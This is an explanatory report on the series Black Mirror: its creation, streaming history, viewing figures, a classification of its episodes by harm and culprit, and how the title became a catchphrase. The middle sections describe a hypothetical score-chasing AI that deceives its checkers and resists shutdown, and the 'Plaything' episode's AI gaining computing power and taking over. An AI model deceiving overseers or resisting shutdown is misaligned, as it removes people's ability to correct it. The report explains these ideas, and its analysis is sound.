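# Black Mirror and public fears about AI and digital technology

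## What is Black Mirror?

*Black Mirror* is a British television series about people and the technology they live with. Charlie Brooker, a comedy writer and former video-game critic, created it, and Channel 4 broadcast the first episode in December 2011. The series is an anthology in which each episode tells a complete story with its own characters. People also use the title to describe real technology that unsettles them. At a 2025 event for the seventh series, Brooker said that somebody tells him "That's a bit 'Black Mirror'" every day. The latest example was a rideable robot horse that a company had unveiled.

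Remarks like these raise the questions of how a television drama's title came to describe the world, and whether the series changed what people fear or only gave them a name for fears they already had. The strongest claim about its influence is that *Black Mirror* drew public concern towards surveillance, social media and conscious copies of people inside computers, and away from the danger of an AI that has its own goals and is far more capable than humans. Whether that could be true depends partly on when people in different countries could watch the series and how many did.

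### How Brooker writes an episode

Brooker developed the series with Annabel Jones, its executive producer, after they worked together on *Screenwipe*, a programme that reviewed television. Their first pitch to Channel 4's head of comedy was for eight half-hour stories by different authors, with technology as a lesser theme. The channel eventually ordered three hour-long episodes.

*Black Mirror* was modelled on *The Twilight Zone*, an American anthology series that ran from 1959 to 1964. Its creator, Rod Serling, used fantastic settings to get contentious subjects such as racism past television censors. In a 2015 Television Academy interview, *A Twilight Zone for the 21st Century*, Brooker said he had come to see the old programme as being about the worries of its day, such as communism and space travel. He asked himself what the equivalent would be now and settled on technology. Rhizome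 made the same comparison in the title of its review, *The Twilight Zone for the Facebook Age*, published the day after the premiere. The reviewer thought the first episode's targets, rolling news and social media, were unambitious.

Brooker told The Music, an Australian magazine, that the title refers to a dark screen. When a phone or television is switched off, the glass reflects whoever is in front of it. He wanted to write about "the way we might be living in 10 minutes' time", so most episodes take place in a world much like the present, with one invented device added. In one, an insurance investigator has a machine that displays what a witness remembers.

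Brooker seldom starts with the device. He said at the 2025 event that he looks for a story, often a horrible dilemma to put somebody in, rather than searching the technology pages for material. He told Television Academy that one episode began on the set of *Dead Set*, his earlier zombie drama, when some local children stopped to photograph an actor running from a zombie. He wondered what it would be like to run for your life while every bystander filmed you and nobody stepped in, and then worked out how that might come about.

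The invented technology also has to be attractive. Jessica Rhoades, an executive producer of the seventh series, said that every episode has a moment when the viewer would like to own the technology. Brooker says that in a typical episode, some "seductively useful-looking technology" enters a person's life and upends it. Not every episode fits this pattern, since the first has no invented device and the sixth series includes a werewolf and a demon.

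Brooker denies that the stories are warnings. He said so in 2015 and again ten years later, when he described the job as putting desirable technology on screen and showing people "messing it up on their own". Others have read them as warnings anyway. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses the series to explain the misuse of personal data on a page titled *A cautionary tale of tech innovation*. Brooker sometimes jokes as if the stories were warnings. The robot horse reminded him of a machine in one of his episodes, and he joked that "we made it clear it wasn't a good idea, and they ignored us". His intentions help explain why the episodes look as they do, but they are weak evidence of what viewers took from the series.

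Brooker prefers stories about ordinary weakness and private ruin to stories about world domination, which bears directly on the claim about superintelligent AI. *Why Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker Doesn't Think Technology Is A Problem*, an article on the film site SlashFilm, quotes a 2014 interview in which he said "The villain is never technology". He said he was bored by science-fiction films in which an evil genius launches something that will enslave everyone. He couldn't relate to them, but he could relate to a man whose obsession with a gadget gradually ruins his life. Those films have a human villain, so they don't quite match what people fear from a superintelligent AI. Still, a writer with this preference will probably not write many stories in which an AI takes over the world.

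### From Channel 4 to Netflix

For its first three years *Black Mirror* was mainly a British programme. American subscribers to the satellite service DirecTV could see it from November 2013, but it gained much more attention in the United States after Netflix added the first two series there on 1 December 2014. In September 2015 Netflix ordered twelve new episodes. By then viewers in about 80 territories could watch the older ones. In March 2016 Netflix outbid Channel 4 for the British rights to the third series with an offer of $40 million, and it released that series worldwide on a single day in October.

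| Release | Date | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Series one (3 episodes) | December 2011 | Channel 4 |
| Series two (3 episodes) | February 2013 | Channel 4 |
| Series one and two, US streaming | 1 December 2014 | Netflix, United States |
| "White Christmas" (special) | 16 December 2014 | Channel 4 |
| Series three (6 episodes) | 21 October 2016 | Netflix, worldwide |
| Series four (6 episodes) | 29 December 2017 | Netflix |
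| *Bandersnatch* (interactive film) | 28 December 2018 | Netflix |
| Series five (3 episodes) | 5 June 2019 | Netflix |
| Series six (5 episodes) | 15 June 2023 | Netflix |
| Series seven (6 episodes) | 10 April 2025 | Netflix |

Black Mirror had 33 episodes and a film when it turned fifteen on 4 December 2026, according to *Prophetische Netflix-Serie Black Mirror wird 15 Jahre alt*, from the German film site Moviepilot. In January 2026, Brooker confirmed that the series would return "just in time for reality to catch up with it" (Glassman, 2026, *Charlie Brooker Reveals Black Mirror Will Return*). Filming began in the UK over the summer, and as of late August Netflix had not set a release date, according to Cormack (2026), in *Black Mirror season 8 gets major production update*.

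The dates limit how much *Black Mirror* could have influenced American opinion about technology. The series can have had very little to do with any shift before December 2014. It could have contributed to a shift after October 2016, since by then anyone with a Netflix subscription could watch it, but other developments in technology during those years might have alarmed people anyway.

### How many people watch it

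The first episode had 2.07 million viewers in Britain. Later Channel 4 episodes drew between about 1.3 and 2 million, where figures exist.

Netflix measures viewing in "views", which its report *What We Watched the Second Half of 2025* (2026) defines as total hours viewed divided by runtime. A series' runtime is the combined length of all its episodes. A person who watches three out of six equally long episodes therefore adds half a view, a person who watches the whole series twice adds two, and a couple who watch it all together add one between them. Because views don't count individual viewers, these numbers aren't directly comparable with the Channel 4 ones.

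On this measure, series seven had 31 million views between its release on 10 April 2025 and the end of June, according to Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025). The most-watched series of that half-year, *Adolescence*, a British drama about a boy arrested for murder, had 145 million. *Black Mirror* did better in the weekly charts. Series six took first place among English-language series with 11.6 million views in one week, according to TheWrap's *‘Black Mirror’ Secures No. 1 Spot on Netflix Top 10 List*, and series seven did the same with 10.6 million in the week of 14 April 2025, according to Netflix (2025).

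It is unclear how many different people those views represent. Netflix defends the measure in *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024* by saying that views correlate closely with the number of people who finish a title. That may well be true for a thriller with a continuous plot, but it is less obviously true for an anthology, where a viewer can watch the two episodes that friends recommend and skip the rest. Thirty-one million views of a six-part series equal about 186 million viewings of an average-length episode, which could come from 31 million people who watched everything or from far more people who each watched one or two episodes. This matters for any argument about influence, because a person who saw only the love story and the space adventure did not see the episodes about surveillance.

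Netflix began ranking its charts by views only in June 2023, so there are no comparable launch figures for the series released in 2016, 2017 and 2019, when *Black Mirror* was first reaching a worldwide audience. The company also concedes that no streaming measure is perfect.

Episodes last roughly 40 to 90 minutes, so 31 million views of series seven account for between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the 95 billion hours that Netflix members watched in the first half of 2025. *Black Mirror* is a hit, but it makes up very little of most people's viewing. More people may well know the title than have seen the episodes, since anyone can pick up a phrase from other people. Advertising also exposes people to parts of the fiction outside the episodes. Michigan Public (2025), an American public radio broadcaster, noted that the campaign for series seven included real advertisements for fictional products,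 such as the Nubbin, a small disc that characters wear on the side of the head to enter virtual worlds.

### Near-term harms, superintelligence and existential risk

The claim that *Black Mirror* moved public fear from one danger to another needs clear names for the dangers.

Near-term harms are those caused by technology that exists or is close to existing. They include surveillance, manipulation, dependence on chatbots, and deepfakes (realistic but fabricated video and audio). In *I Don’t Want to Keep Up*, the newsletter writer Ormerod describes one that was spreading on Instagram. People take videos from small accounts, use AI to put a fake face on the creator's body, and collect the creator's audience under a new name. She writes "We are in Black Mirror" after listing such episodes.

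A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Suppose a company builds such a system to do medical research and trains it by rewarding results that score well. The system might learn to pursue high scores rather than cures. It would then have a reason to deceive the people who check its work, because an honest account would lower its scores, and a reason to stop them from switching it off, because it could no longer score anything. It would not need malice or consciousness to do this. The staff would notice and correct the mistake in a weaker system, but a superintelligence might be able to prevent them.

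An existential risk is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. One example, which need not involve AI, is an engineered virus that leaves no survivors. Many people who fear a misaligned superintelligence also regard it as an existential risk, because they think a system able to outwit everyone could take control and keep it for good. But a misaligned superintelligence is a kind of machine, not a scale of disaster, and if people managed to stop it in time, there would be no existential catastrophe. "Near-term" describes the technology that does the damage, not how far off superintelligence is, so someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can still find the term useful.

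People can worry about all of these at once without contradicting themselves. Evidence that AI fakes steal people's livelihoods does not count against the claim that a superintelligence might escape human control. It may even count slightly in favour, since if a company cannot keep a simple system from causing harm, the public has some reason to doubt that it could manage a much more powerful one.

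Public figures do combine such worries. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave a speech in Qatar about the dangers of AI. Pearl (2026) reports in *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China* that she spoke of defenders hurrying in recent weeks to patch cybersecurity weaknesses, which is a near-term harm. She also urged Britain and its allies to agree on crisis hotlines with China, so that humans would keep control of the mechanisms of power. Her concern about human control is broader than misaligned superintelligence but includes it.

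Even if these fears are consistent with each other, people have limited attention and may worry about whichever danger is easiest to picture. A stolen face is much easier to picture than a machine that quietly pursues the wrong goal. Whether fearing the first makes people fear the second less is an empirical question.

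## Which dangers do its episodes show?

Most *Black Mirror* episodes show people hurting other people with a device that works as its makers intended. Few show a machine with aims of its own, and only "Plaything", from April 2025, shows an AI that may take control of humanity. The claim that the series turned public fear away from superintelligence depends on roughly this balance, which is worth checking episode by episode.

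### A count of the episodes

The table sorts the 33 episodes and the interactive film *Bandersnatch* by their main harm and its cause. The main harm is the one most of the plot is about. The cause is whoever or whatever chooses the harmful act. When a device does what its user or owner wants, the user or owner counts as the cause. A machine counts as the cause only if it selects its own actions without a person directing it.

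One reader classified and counted the episodes for this report using plot summaries, so another reader would probably classify a few differently.

| Main harm | A person or small group | A crowd | A company or state | A machine | No clear culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, spying and exposure (5) | "The Entire History of You", "Shut Up and Dance", "Arkangel", "Crocodile" | | "Joan Is Awful" | | |
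| Social media, rating and public spectacle (9) | "The National Anthem", "Hated in the Nation", "Loch Henry", "Mazey Day" | "Nosedive" | "Fifteen Million Merits", "White Bear", "The Waldo Moment", "Smithereens" | | |
| Copied or simulated people (9) | "Be Right Back", "USS Callister", "Black Museum", "Rachel, Jack and Ashley Too", "USS Callister: Into Infinity" | | "White Christmas", "Hang the DJ", "Hotel Reverie" | | "San Junipero" |
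| Control of the brain or senses (4) | "Bête Noire" | | "Playtest", "Men Against Fire", "Common People" | | |
| Machines that attack or take over (2) | | | | "Metalhead", "Plaything" | |
| Other private or supernatural trouble (5) | "Striking Vipers", "Beyond the Sea", "Eulogy" | | | | *Bandersnatch*, "Demon 79" |
| **Total (34)** | **17** | **1** | **11** | **2** | **3** |

Of the 34 stories, 23 are about spying, social media or digital copies of people, the subjects usually associated with the series. People, counting companies and states, cause the harm in 29 stories, and machines cause it in two.

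Several of these placings are doubtful. "Loch Henry", about a true-crime documentary, and "Mazey Day", about celebrity photographers, don't need any new technology. "San Junipero", where the dead live on in a simulated resort, and "Hang the DJ" end happily, so they may not show a harm. Leaving out these four episodes lowers the total to 19. Keeping them and adding "Beyond the Sea", whose astronauts transfer their consciousness into replica bodies, and "Common People" raises it to 25, since those two stories also involve moving or running a mind by machine.

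A machine is the culprit in one to three of the stories, depending on the definition. "Metalhead" does not count if the machine must have a goal that nobody gave it. "Playtest" might count, because its horror game learns a player's fears and uses them against him. But a company runs that experiment, and the player dies because a phone call interferes with the equipment.

"Demon 79" barely belongs in the table. Lee (2023) notes in *How Does That Rule-Breaking Black Mirror Episode ‘Demon 79’ End?* that its title sequence carries the label "A Red Mirror film", which Brooker described as adjacent to *Black Mirror*. But the episode does end in nuclear war. "Metalhead" takes place after an unexplained collapse of society, and in "Bête Noire" a woman uses a reality-altering computer to make herself empress of the universe. The series has therefore depicted disaster on the largest scale more often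 than it has depicted an AI causing one.

Academic writing on the series tends to group episodes by theme without counting culprits. *Black Mirror and Narratives of Technological Malaise* (Hyland, 2026) treats "Smithereens", "The Waldo Moment" and "Fifteen Million Merits" as stories about the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention for profit, and the table also puts all three in one cell. A student paper, *A Rhetorical Analysis of Black Mirror* (Boren, 2015), covers four early episodes. It pairs "The Entire History of You" with "Be Right Back" because both concern damage to relationships, while the table separates them because one is about recording and the other about an imitation of a dead man. Such choices affect the totals for each kind of harm a good deal, but they affect the small number of machine culprits much less.

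### Recording, rating, blackmail and a subscription

In "The Entire History of You" (2011), people have a "grain" behind the ear that stores their memories and replays them in their eyes or on a screen. At a dinner party, Liam becomes suspicious of how his wife, Ffion, behaves towards her friend Jonas. At home she admits to an old relationship but contradicts herself about the details. Liam drinks through the night, goes to Jonas's house and forces him to delete every memory he has of her. When Liam later replays the scene, he notices that one of those memories showed Ffion in bed. He makes her play her own recording of the affair, which dates from around the time their child was conceived. Alone in the house, he tries to cut out his grain with a razor.

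The grain never malfunctions, and Liam's suspicion turns out to be correct. Because of the grain, he can demand proof from his wife instead of having to decide whether to believe her, and she has no way to hide anything.

In "Nosedive" (2016), which has no villain, people rate each other out of five after each encounter, and the average decides what a person can rent, drive or board. Lacie has 4.2 and needs 4.5 for a better apartment, so she eagerly agrees to be maid of honour at a childhood friend's wedding. When the airline cancels her flight, her score is too low to book another. She argues with the staff and receives a penalty that makes each bad rating count for more. She can then get only a rundown car, which breaks down, and her friend withdraws the invitation because of Lacie's rating. Lacie turns up anyway, grabs a knife during her speech and goes to prison, where she and another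 inmate happily insult each other with no scores to lose.

Each person who marks Lacie down harms her only slightly, but the losses compound because a lower score gets her worse service, which leads to quarrels that lower her score again.

"Shut Up and Dance" (2016) depicts blackmail using technology that already exists. Hackers record a young man, Kenny, through his webcam while he masturbates, and threaten to release the video unless he follows orders. Kenny collects a cake from another blackmail victim and takes it to a hotel, where he meets Hector, who had come to cheat on his wife. They drive to a bank, which Kenny robs. He then has to fight another victim to the death while a drone films them. The hackers release the webcam video anyway, and Kenny's mother learns that he had been looking at child sexual abuse images. The blackmail works because each order seems less terrible than exposure,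 and because every crime the victims commit gives them more to hide.

"Common People" (2025) is about a company that keeps a woman alive for a monthly fee. Amanda, a teacher, has a brain tumour, and a start-up called Rivermind offers to run the lost part of her brain from its servers. According to *Black Mirror 'Common People' Ending Explained*, on Netflix's publicity site Tudum, the surgery is free and the subscription costs $300 a month. Amanda must sleep longer than before and stay within range of the signal. Soon she sleeps even longer because the servers need more of her energy, and she and her husband, Mike, find that the coverage area is smaller than they had believed. A better tier costs another $500 a month.

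On the basic tier Amanda also starts reciting adverts without knowing it, which gets her into trouble at school. Mike pays for the upgrade by humiliating himself on a livestreaming site, but he loses his job after a co-worker finds out and can no longer afford it. A year later he smothers Amanda at her request while she recites an advert.

In an NPR interview, *‘Black Mirror’ creator pulls from reality in dystopian season 7, out now*, Brooker said he wanted to write about how technology services get worse over time. His own Amazon device, which he used as an intercom and photo frame, had started showing adverts that he couldn't turn off. He could unplug it, but Amanda would die if she left Rivermind, so the company can make the cheap tier as bad as it likes.

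### Is the subject human nature?

Brooker himself says people are the problem in these stories. He told NPR that in almost all the episodes somebody misuses a device, fails to think ahead, or acts out of fear, jealousy or weakness, while the technology is "a neutral tool". Hyland also concludes that the cruelty comes from what malign people do with technology.

An early and more elaborate version of this reading is Ribbonfarm's *Black Mirror as Hell-Is-Other-People Futurism*, a blog essay written when only seven episodes existed. It describes the series as a contest of humans against humans, which technology speeds up. Each of the first six episodes sets two things that people treasure against each other. "The National Anthem", where a kidnapper demands that the prime minister have sex with a pig on live television, sets human dignity against a hostage's life. "White Bear", where a theme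 park punishes a murderer's accomplice by terrorising her every day and then wiping her memory, sets justice against the wish not to be cruel. The essay also observes that the hero's crisis never threatens the wider society, which has got used to the new device and carries on.

Ribbonfarm's prediction that such bleak endings would keep the series from catching on in the United States was wrong, but its description of the series has held up fairly well. The description fits all four plots above, none of which puts society itself in danger. It also helps explain why the series so rarely features a misaligned superintelligence. If technology is always a tool that somebody uses, a story about a machine with its own goals doesn't fit the formula.

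MTV's *'Black Mirror'* takes the opposite view, that people soon lose control of a convenience or diversion they think they are masters of. Its example is "Be Right Back" (2013), in which a grieving woman, Martha, buys an AI imitation of her dead boyfriend and then an android body for it. The episode only partly supports this view. Martha does lose control of her situation, but the android is so obedient that it begins to comply when she orders it to jump off a cliff. She is repelled because it has no will of its own, as MTV itself says.

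The word "neutral" is harder to defend. A webcam may be neutral, but Rivermind's designers chose to make a patient speak adverts and to charge for removing them. Blaming human nature for that understates the company's responsibility. Vocásek (2024), in *Who Is Awful?*, argues that the AI in *Black Mirror* can be read as a comment on alienated labour (work the worker doesn't control), and that the technology can't be separated from the people around it. On that view, the table's division between human and machine culprits is too simple. The count can still show who chooses the harmful act, but not how much a device's design shaped that choice.

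### Machines that kill and machines that match

Three episodes from before 2025 come closest to depicting autonomous AI. In "Hated in the Nation" (2016), a company called Granular has built swarms of robotic bees to replace the dying real ones. Garrett Scholes, a former employee, uses some of them to kill whoever is named most often each day with the hashtag #DeathTo. He can find his targets because the government had paid for the bees on condition that it could use them for mass surveillance, and they recognise faces.

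People gave the bees all their goals. Granular built them to pollinate, the government added spying, and Scholes used them to kill. People could also have stopped him. Detective Karin Parke suspects that the deactivation code found on Scholes's hard drive is a trap, but a National Crime Agency official insists on using it. The bees shut down, then restart and kill all 387,036 people who had used the hashtag. A system that nobody can switch off is also central to fears about superintelligence, but the off switch in this episode fails because a man has sabotaged it, while people who fear a misaligned superintelligence expect the system itself to resist.

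The threat in "Metalhead" (2017) is a machine rather than a human villain. A four-legged robot "dog" kills Bella's two companions during a warehouse break-in, then chases her across the countryside. The episode doesn't explain what the dogs are for, but Brooker and the director, David Slade, intended them to be weapons left over from a war. In Brooker's first script, a man operated the dog from home and took a break to bathe his children. Brooker cut him to keep the story simple, which turned a story about remote killing into one about a machine acting alone.

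Whoever deployed the dog presumably gave it the goal of finding and killing intruders. It is clever enough to drive a van, but it is not superintelligent. Bella climbs a tree and drains its battery by throwing sweets at it, so that it keeps powering up. The next day she blinds it with paint and destroys it with a shotgun. Its last act is to fire trackers into her body, and more dogs approach. Nobody seems to be left who could call them off. The episode can fairly be seen as a warning about autonomous weapons. It is much less about an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, because the dogs may be doing exactly what their makers wanted.

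In "Hang the DJ" (2017) a device called Coach assigns people to romantic partners and sets how long each relationship will last. Frank and Amy like each other, but Coach keeps sending them to other people. They rebel, climb the wall around their world and discover that they are simulations. A dating app has run 1,000 copies of the couple, and 998 pairs chose to escape together, so it rates the real Frank and Amy as a 99.8 per cent match.

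Coach seems to be a tyrant until the last few minutes, but the app's only task is to produce an accurate score, which its makers assigned it on their customers' behalf. The real couple could presumably delete it. The simulated couples can't stop it, because it measures whether they rebel. Whether it wrongs them depends on whether they are conscious, which is a question about digital minds rather than a machine seizing power.

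### "Plaything" and the argument for AI takeover

"Plaything" opens in 2034, when police arrest Cameron Walker for shoplifting and question him about an old murder. Flashbacks show the story he tells them. In 1994 he is an anxious young reviewer for a video-game magazine. He visits the programmer Colin Ritman, who shows him small digital creatures called Thronglets. Colin believes they can feel. Hatchett (2025) writes in *Let's Delve into Black Mirror's Ambiguous Ending to 'Plaything'* that Colin has disguised them as a game to get funding. Cameron steals a copy and raises the creatures at home, where they multiply into a collective, the Throng, and need more and more computing power. On LSD, he finds he can understand their language. When Lump, a drug dealer who often stays at the flat, tortures and kills many of the creatures for fun, Cameron strangles him.

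Cameron then spends four decades adding hardware for the Throng and surgically installs a port in his head. His arrest is part of the plan. During questioning he draws a symbol and shows it to the security camera, which is connected to the government's central computer. The symbol is code that lets the Throng take over the computer and send a signal through the emergency broadcast system. Everyone in the police station collapses, and Cameron smiles and reaches out a hand to the detective who had been beating him.

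Cameron says the Throng wants to merge with human minds and end conflict. Nobody gave it that goal, since Colin had made creatures that would develop by themselves. People could have stopped it for a long time, until the police gave Cameron a pen. Colin tried by wiping the program from his company's computers after ranting about a "basilisk", but Cameron already had a copy. What's on Netflix's *Black Mirror Season 7* connects the word with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes those who knew about it and didn't help to create it.

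The imagined medical AI that pursues high scores has a reason to deceive its makers and to avoid being switched off. People who argue that an AI might seize control usually add that such a system would also seek more computing power, which helps with almost any goal, and that once it is strong enough it can act before anyone can respond. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that compares thirteen risks from superintelligence with historical events, stresses that an agent with a decisive lead in intelligence and strategy could escape formal checks and balances.

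"Plaything" follows this argument closely. The Throng has aims that Colin didn't choose, survives his attempt to delete it, gets hardware through a human helper and stays hidden for decades. It then makes a single move through a computer that the state relies on, and the detective understands the danger too late to stop it.

The biggest difference is why people have something to fear. The Thronglets can suffer, and a man has tortured them. According to Horror Obsessive's *Connection Comes at a Cost in ‘Black Mirror’* (2025), the episode is about how humanity treats forms of life it considers beneath it. Will Poulter, who plays Colin, told Hatchett that the episode's message is to treat others as you would like them to treat you. A viewer might reasonably conclude that people could have avoided the danger by being kinder. But the argument for AI takeover doesn't depend on the AI having feelings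 or a grievance. The medical AI would resist being switched off even if everyone had always treated it well.

The Throng's route to power is also odd. It depends on theft, LSD and one lonely man who scavenges parts for forty years, whereas people who worry about superintelligence usually expect a company to build the system on purpose and supply it with enormous computing power because it is profitable. In that case, the company's leaders would make the decisions about safety.

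The ending leaves open whether anything terrible has happened. Brooker told Hatchett that he wanted viewers to be unsure whether it was good or bad. According to CarterMatt's *Black Mirror season 7*, Brooker told Entertainment Weekly that people woke up and opened their eyes in the original script. Lewis Gribben, who plays the young Cameron, thinks his character has "enslaved everyone to be peaceful" and compares the result to a dictatorship. Den of Geek's *Black Mirror Season 7 Episode 4 Review* asks whether the Throng upgraded the human brain or carried out an extinction event.

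The table lists the episode as a case of a machine doing harm because the Throng sets out to alter everyone's brain without asking, which is a harm even if people enjoy the result. Viewers also have little reason to trust the cheerful account of its plans, which comes from Cameron, who has served the creatures for most of his life and has connected his brain to them. An AI that meant to kill everyone would have good reason to give him the same account.

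Artlink's *Blind spots and possibilities*, an essay on AI in fiction, praises *Black Mirror* for departing from clichéd stories of AI takeover, but adds that both kinds of story can push people towards panic. The series clearly did avoid takeover stories for most of its history. The nearest it came was a pack of robot dogs, until "Plaything", the 31st of its 33 episodes, which appeared more than thirteen years after the first.

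## How did the title become a figure of speech?

People associate the name *Black Mirror* with technology, even though the series includes a werewolf and a space adventure, partly because Channel 4 turned down a script. Brooker told the screenwriter August (2019), in the podcast interview *The One with Charlie Brooker*, that the series had "become sort of shorthand" for technology. One of the early scripts was an earnest drama about the Iraq War with no technology in it. A new head of the channel disliked it and was ready to drop the whole series, so Brooker pitched the story of the prime minister and the pig instead. He then noticed that social media ran throughout that story and that the other two episodes were also about technology. He decided only then that gadgets could do for *Black Mirror* what the supernatural had done for *The Twilight Zone*. If the channel had liked the war script,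 people might now associate the title with a wider range of modern troubles.

### From a programme's name to a description

Channel 4 may have been among the first to use the title as an adjective. After the second series, it asked Brooker and Jones for detailed synopses of four new episodes. In The Independent's *Charlie Brooker claims Channel 4 ‘effectively cancelled’ Black Mirror*, Brooker recalls being told that the ideas "weren't very Black Mirror". Jones says they tried to get a meeting to find out what that meant and never got a clear answer. One of the ideas later became part of "White Christmas", which Channel 4 broadcast. Only the programme's makers have told this story, and they told it years afterwards, so the wording may not be exact. If it is, Channel 4 was already judging ideas by how "Black Mirror" they were after only six episodes.

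The channel was comparing a story with the programme, but in the more familiar use people compare real life with it. Americans were doing so within a month of the series' arrival on Netflix there. In *I can't stop comparing everything to Black Mirror*, an essay published on the technology site The Verge on 31 December 2014, Dzieza (2014) reported a friend's remark that the best thing about the show was that he "finally has a term" for a certain kind of technological anxiety. *Black Mirror sweeps nation*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes two of Dzieza's examples from that year: the hack of Sony Pictures, in which intruders published the company's private emails, and Gamergate, a campaign of online harassment aimed largely at women in the video-game world. Neither needed an invented device and no episode had told either story, so Dzieza was already using the title for a mood more than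 for a plot.

The friend's word "finally" suggests that he had the anxiety before he had a name for it. That fits the view that the series gave a name to fears people already had. This is only one anecdote, though, and a name can also strengthen a fear by making it easier to share.

By the third series, in late 2016, the comparison was common enough to irritate people. Schroeder, in *Reality outpaces fiction in ‘Black Mirror’ season 3*, noted that many people online were saying reality felt more and more like an episode. A columnist in HiLobrow's *All My Stars (43)* hoped people would stop making the comparison and recognise that these experiences were simply "like 2016". In June 2019, less than five years after Dzieza's friend had welcomed the term, VICE's *Charlie Brooker Promises He Won’t Pull a ‘Game of Thrones’ on Us* described "so Black Mirror" as "a bit of a catch-all cliché", but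 granted that the episodes had become a useful way to make sense of real horrors.

The phrase also caught on in Portuguese. According to Pátria's *Isso não é muito Black Mirror*, a review of the sixth series, "isso é muito Black Mirror" ("that's very Black Mirror") became a catchphrase in Brazil, usually for an odd situation involving a device. A chapter of Morais's dissertation, held by the University of Coimbra in Portugal, is titled "Isso é muito Black Mirror Cyberpunk!", a joke that depends on readers knowing the catchphrase.

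A Pátria's title means "That's not very Black Mirror". It refers to viewers, including the singer Anitta, who disliked the sixth series because so little of it seemed to concern technology. Channel 4 had reportedly made the same complaint about ten years before, but these viewers could say what was missing. Brooker had anticipated the complaint, saying before the release that he wanted "to stretch the parameters of what 'a Black Mirror episode' even is", as The Independent reported.

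He then took the opposite approach. In a recording Netflix published of the 2025 event for the seventh series, he described the new episodes as "a return to OG 'Black Mirror'", meaning the original kind. In January 2026 he told Glassman that he hoped the eighth series would be "more Black Mirror than ever". He also recalled a producer calling "Common People" "the distilled essence of Black Mirror", and said that his next project, a crime thriller, was "very much not Black Mirror". Brooker never defines this quality, but the choice of "Common People" suggests that it may involve technology like the episode's ever-worsening subscription.

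### What a speaker means by it

When somebody sees the rideable robot horse from the start of Brooker's anecdote and says "this is so Black Mirror", they take it for granted that the machine is plausible, since it exists or soon will, and they find it disturbing. Often they are also reproaching the people who built it for not seeing the trouble coming when a television writer could imagine something like it.

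The reproach is the easiest of these to drop. "It's so Black Mirror, and I don't think anyone saw it coming" makes sense. "It's so Black Mirror, and there's nothing creepy about it" sounds like a contradiction, and "It's so Black Mirror, but it could never work" is odd too, because a gadget that could never work belongs to ordinary science fiction. People who want the reproach have their own version of the phrase. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki and so a weak source on usage, lists a British "just like Black Mirror" meme and compares it to the complaint that George Orwell's *1984* was not an instruction manual.

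Brooker came close to defining the term in late 2017, when ShortList asked him to judge six comparisons people had made to the show, for *We got Charlie Brooker to rate real life 'Black Mirror' events*. He was doubtful about a Japanese company that rents out actors as friends, because he couldn't see the story and wanted "a more high-tech element". He also thought an urn that grows a tree from a person's ashes needed changing, and suggested a version in which somebody puts a conscious copy of a dead relative inside a plant and torments it by watering it with ice cubes. He was happier with Amazon Key, which let couriers unlock customers' front doors, and thought it was "like the first couple of minutes of a Black Mirror episode".

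His answers suggest that he looks for a piece of technology and a worsening chain of events. The remark about Amazon Key also shows that people can apply the phrase to a product that has not yet hurt anybody. They treat the launch as an opening scene and leave the listener to imagine the rest. The phrase is quick to use and hard to refute because the speaker never has to say what will go wrong, for whom, or how likely it is.

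Most speakers are less strict than Brooker. The Hedgehog Review's *Mirror Mirror* complains that the fear in the series is rooted in technology but its exact object is unclear. That vagueness may be a fault in a drama, but it helps a catchphrase spread, because speakers can apply it to nearly any unpleasant surprise. By 2020 people were applying it to the coronavirus pandemic and to police violence against black Americans. Quartz's *The problem with using Black Mirror memes to talk about racism* objected to the second use. Many black Americans had lived with such violence long before the series existed, and speakers who compare it to a television plot treat it as something that is just happening, in which they have no part. The objection shows that speakers who use the phrase usually also imply that the situation is new.

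### Warnings, jokes, headlines and advertisements

People use similar words for different purposes, and one is to warn. After her best friend's sudden death, Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot to imitate him, a kind of program now often called a griefbot. She had watched *Black Mirror* before she started. According to MTV, her friends warned her that she hadn't learned the lesson of the series, but she carried on and found the bot a comfort. Brooker repeated in *Charlie Brooker interview* (Shepherd, 2019) that his stories "are not warnings", and added that technological progress is inevitable. Kuyda's friends evidently took the series as a warning anyway, and used it to try to change what she did.

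ShortList's list also included "Bagelgate", in which nobody wanted to change anything. On a train to Peterborough in February 2017, a young woman put a bagel on a stranger's head, and the quarrel grew until passengers were chanting and throwing bread out of the windows. The man who filmed it told newspapers that it was "like an episode of Black Mirror". Brooker replied that bread products "don't feature too heavily" in the series, though he did recognise how a small incident had spiralled.

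Headline writers use the title to tell readers that fiction has come true. For the fifteenth anniversary, Moviepilot called *Black Mirror* "prophetic" in its headline and announced that one episode had already become real. The episode was "Be Right Back", which features an android copy of a dead boyfriend. Such a headline leads readers to assume that real products match the story before they have read the article. BGR's *5 Best Black Mirror Episodes, Ranked*, which also looks back over fifteen years, makes a milder claim. It says the show's early technology was close enough to feel familiar but too distant to frighten, while the devices in the seventh series could become real quite soon. Other anniversary articles were simply about the programme, such as *«Черному зеркалу» — 15 лет* ("*Black Mirror* is 15") in the Russian newspaper Sport-Express, which lists ten facts about the series.

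Netflix uses the comparison as a selling point, although a disturbing resemblance to the programme is bad news for the maker of a robot horse. The article on Netflix's publicity site that announced the eighth series had "More Black Mirror than ever" under its headline.

These purposes can be hard to tell apart. In 2020 several news outlets reported that Netflix had put up advertisements at bus stops in Madrid with the words "6th season. Live now" on a reflective surface, so that passers-by would see themselves in the next series. Quartz found that a Madrid agency, Brotherad, had made the image in Photoshop as a speculative advertisement, that nobody had ever installed it and that Netflix was not involved. The image spread as news because so many people agreed with its joke.

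A title must be even more familiar to be parodied. On 26 August 2026 Disney+ released "Yellow Mirror", a special episode of the cartoon *The Simpsons*, whose characters are yellow. Prensa Libre's *Los Simpson parodian a Black Mirror en “Yellow Mirror”* (2026) describes two stories, one in which a faulty lamp reveals a painful truth about what Homer, the father, believes is real, and another in which an AI tablet befriends the baby, Maggie, and controls her. Matt Selman, an executive producer, described the episode as a cross between *Black Mirror* and the cartoon's Halloween specials.

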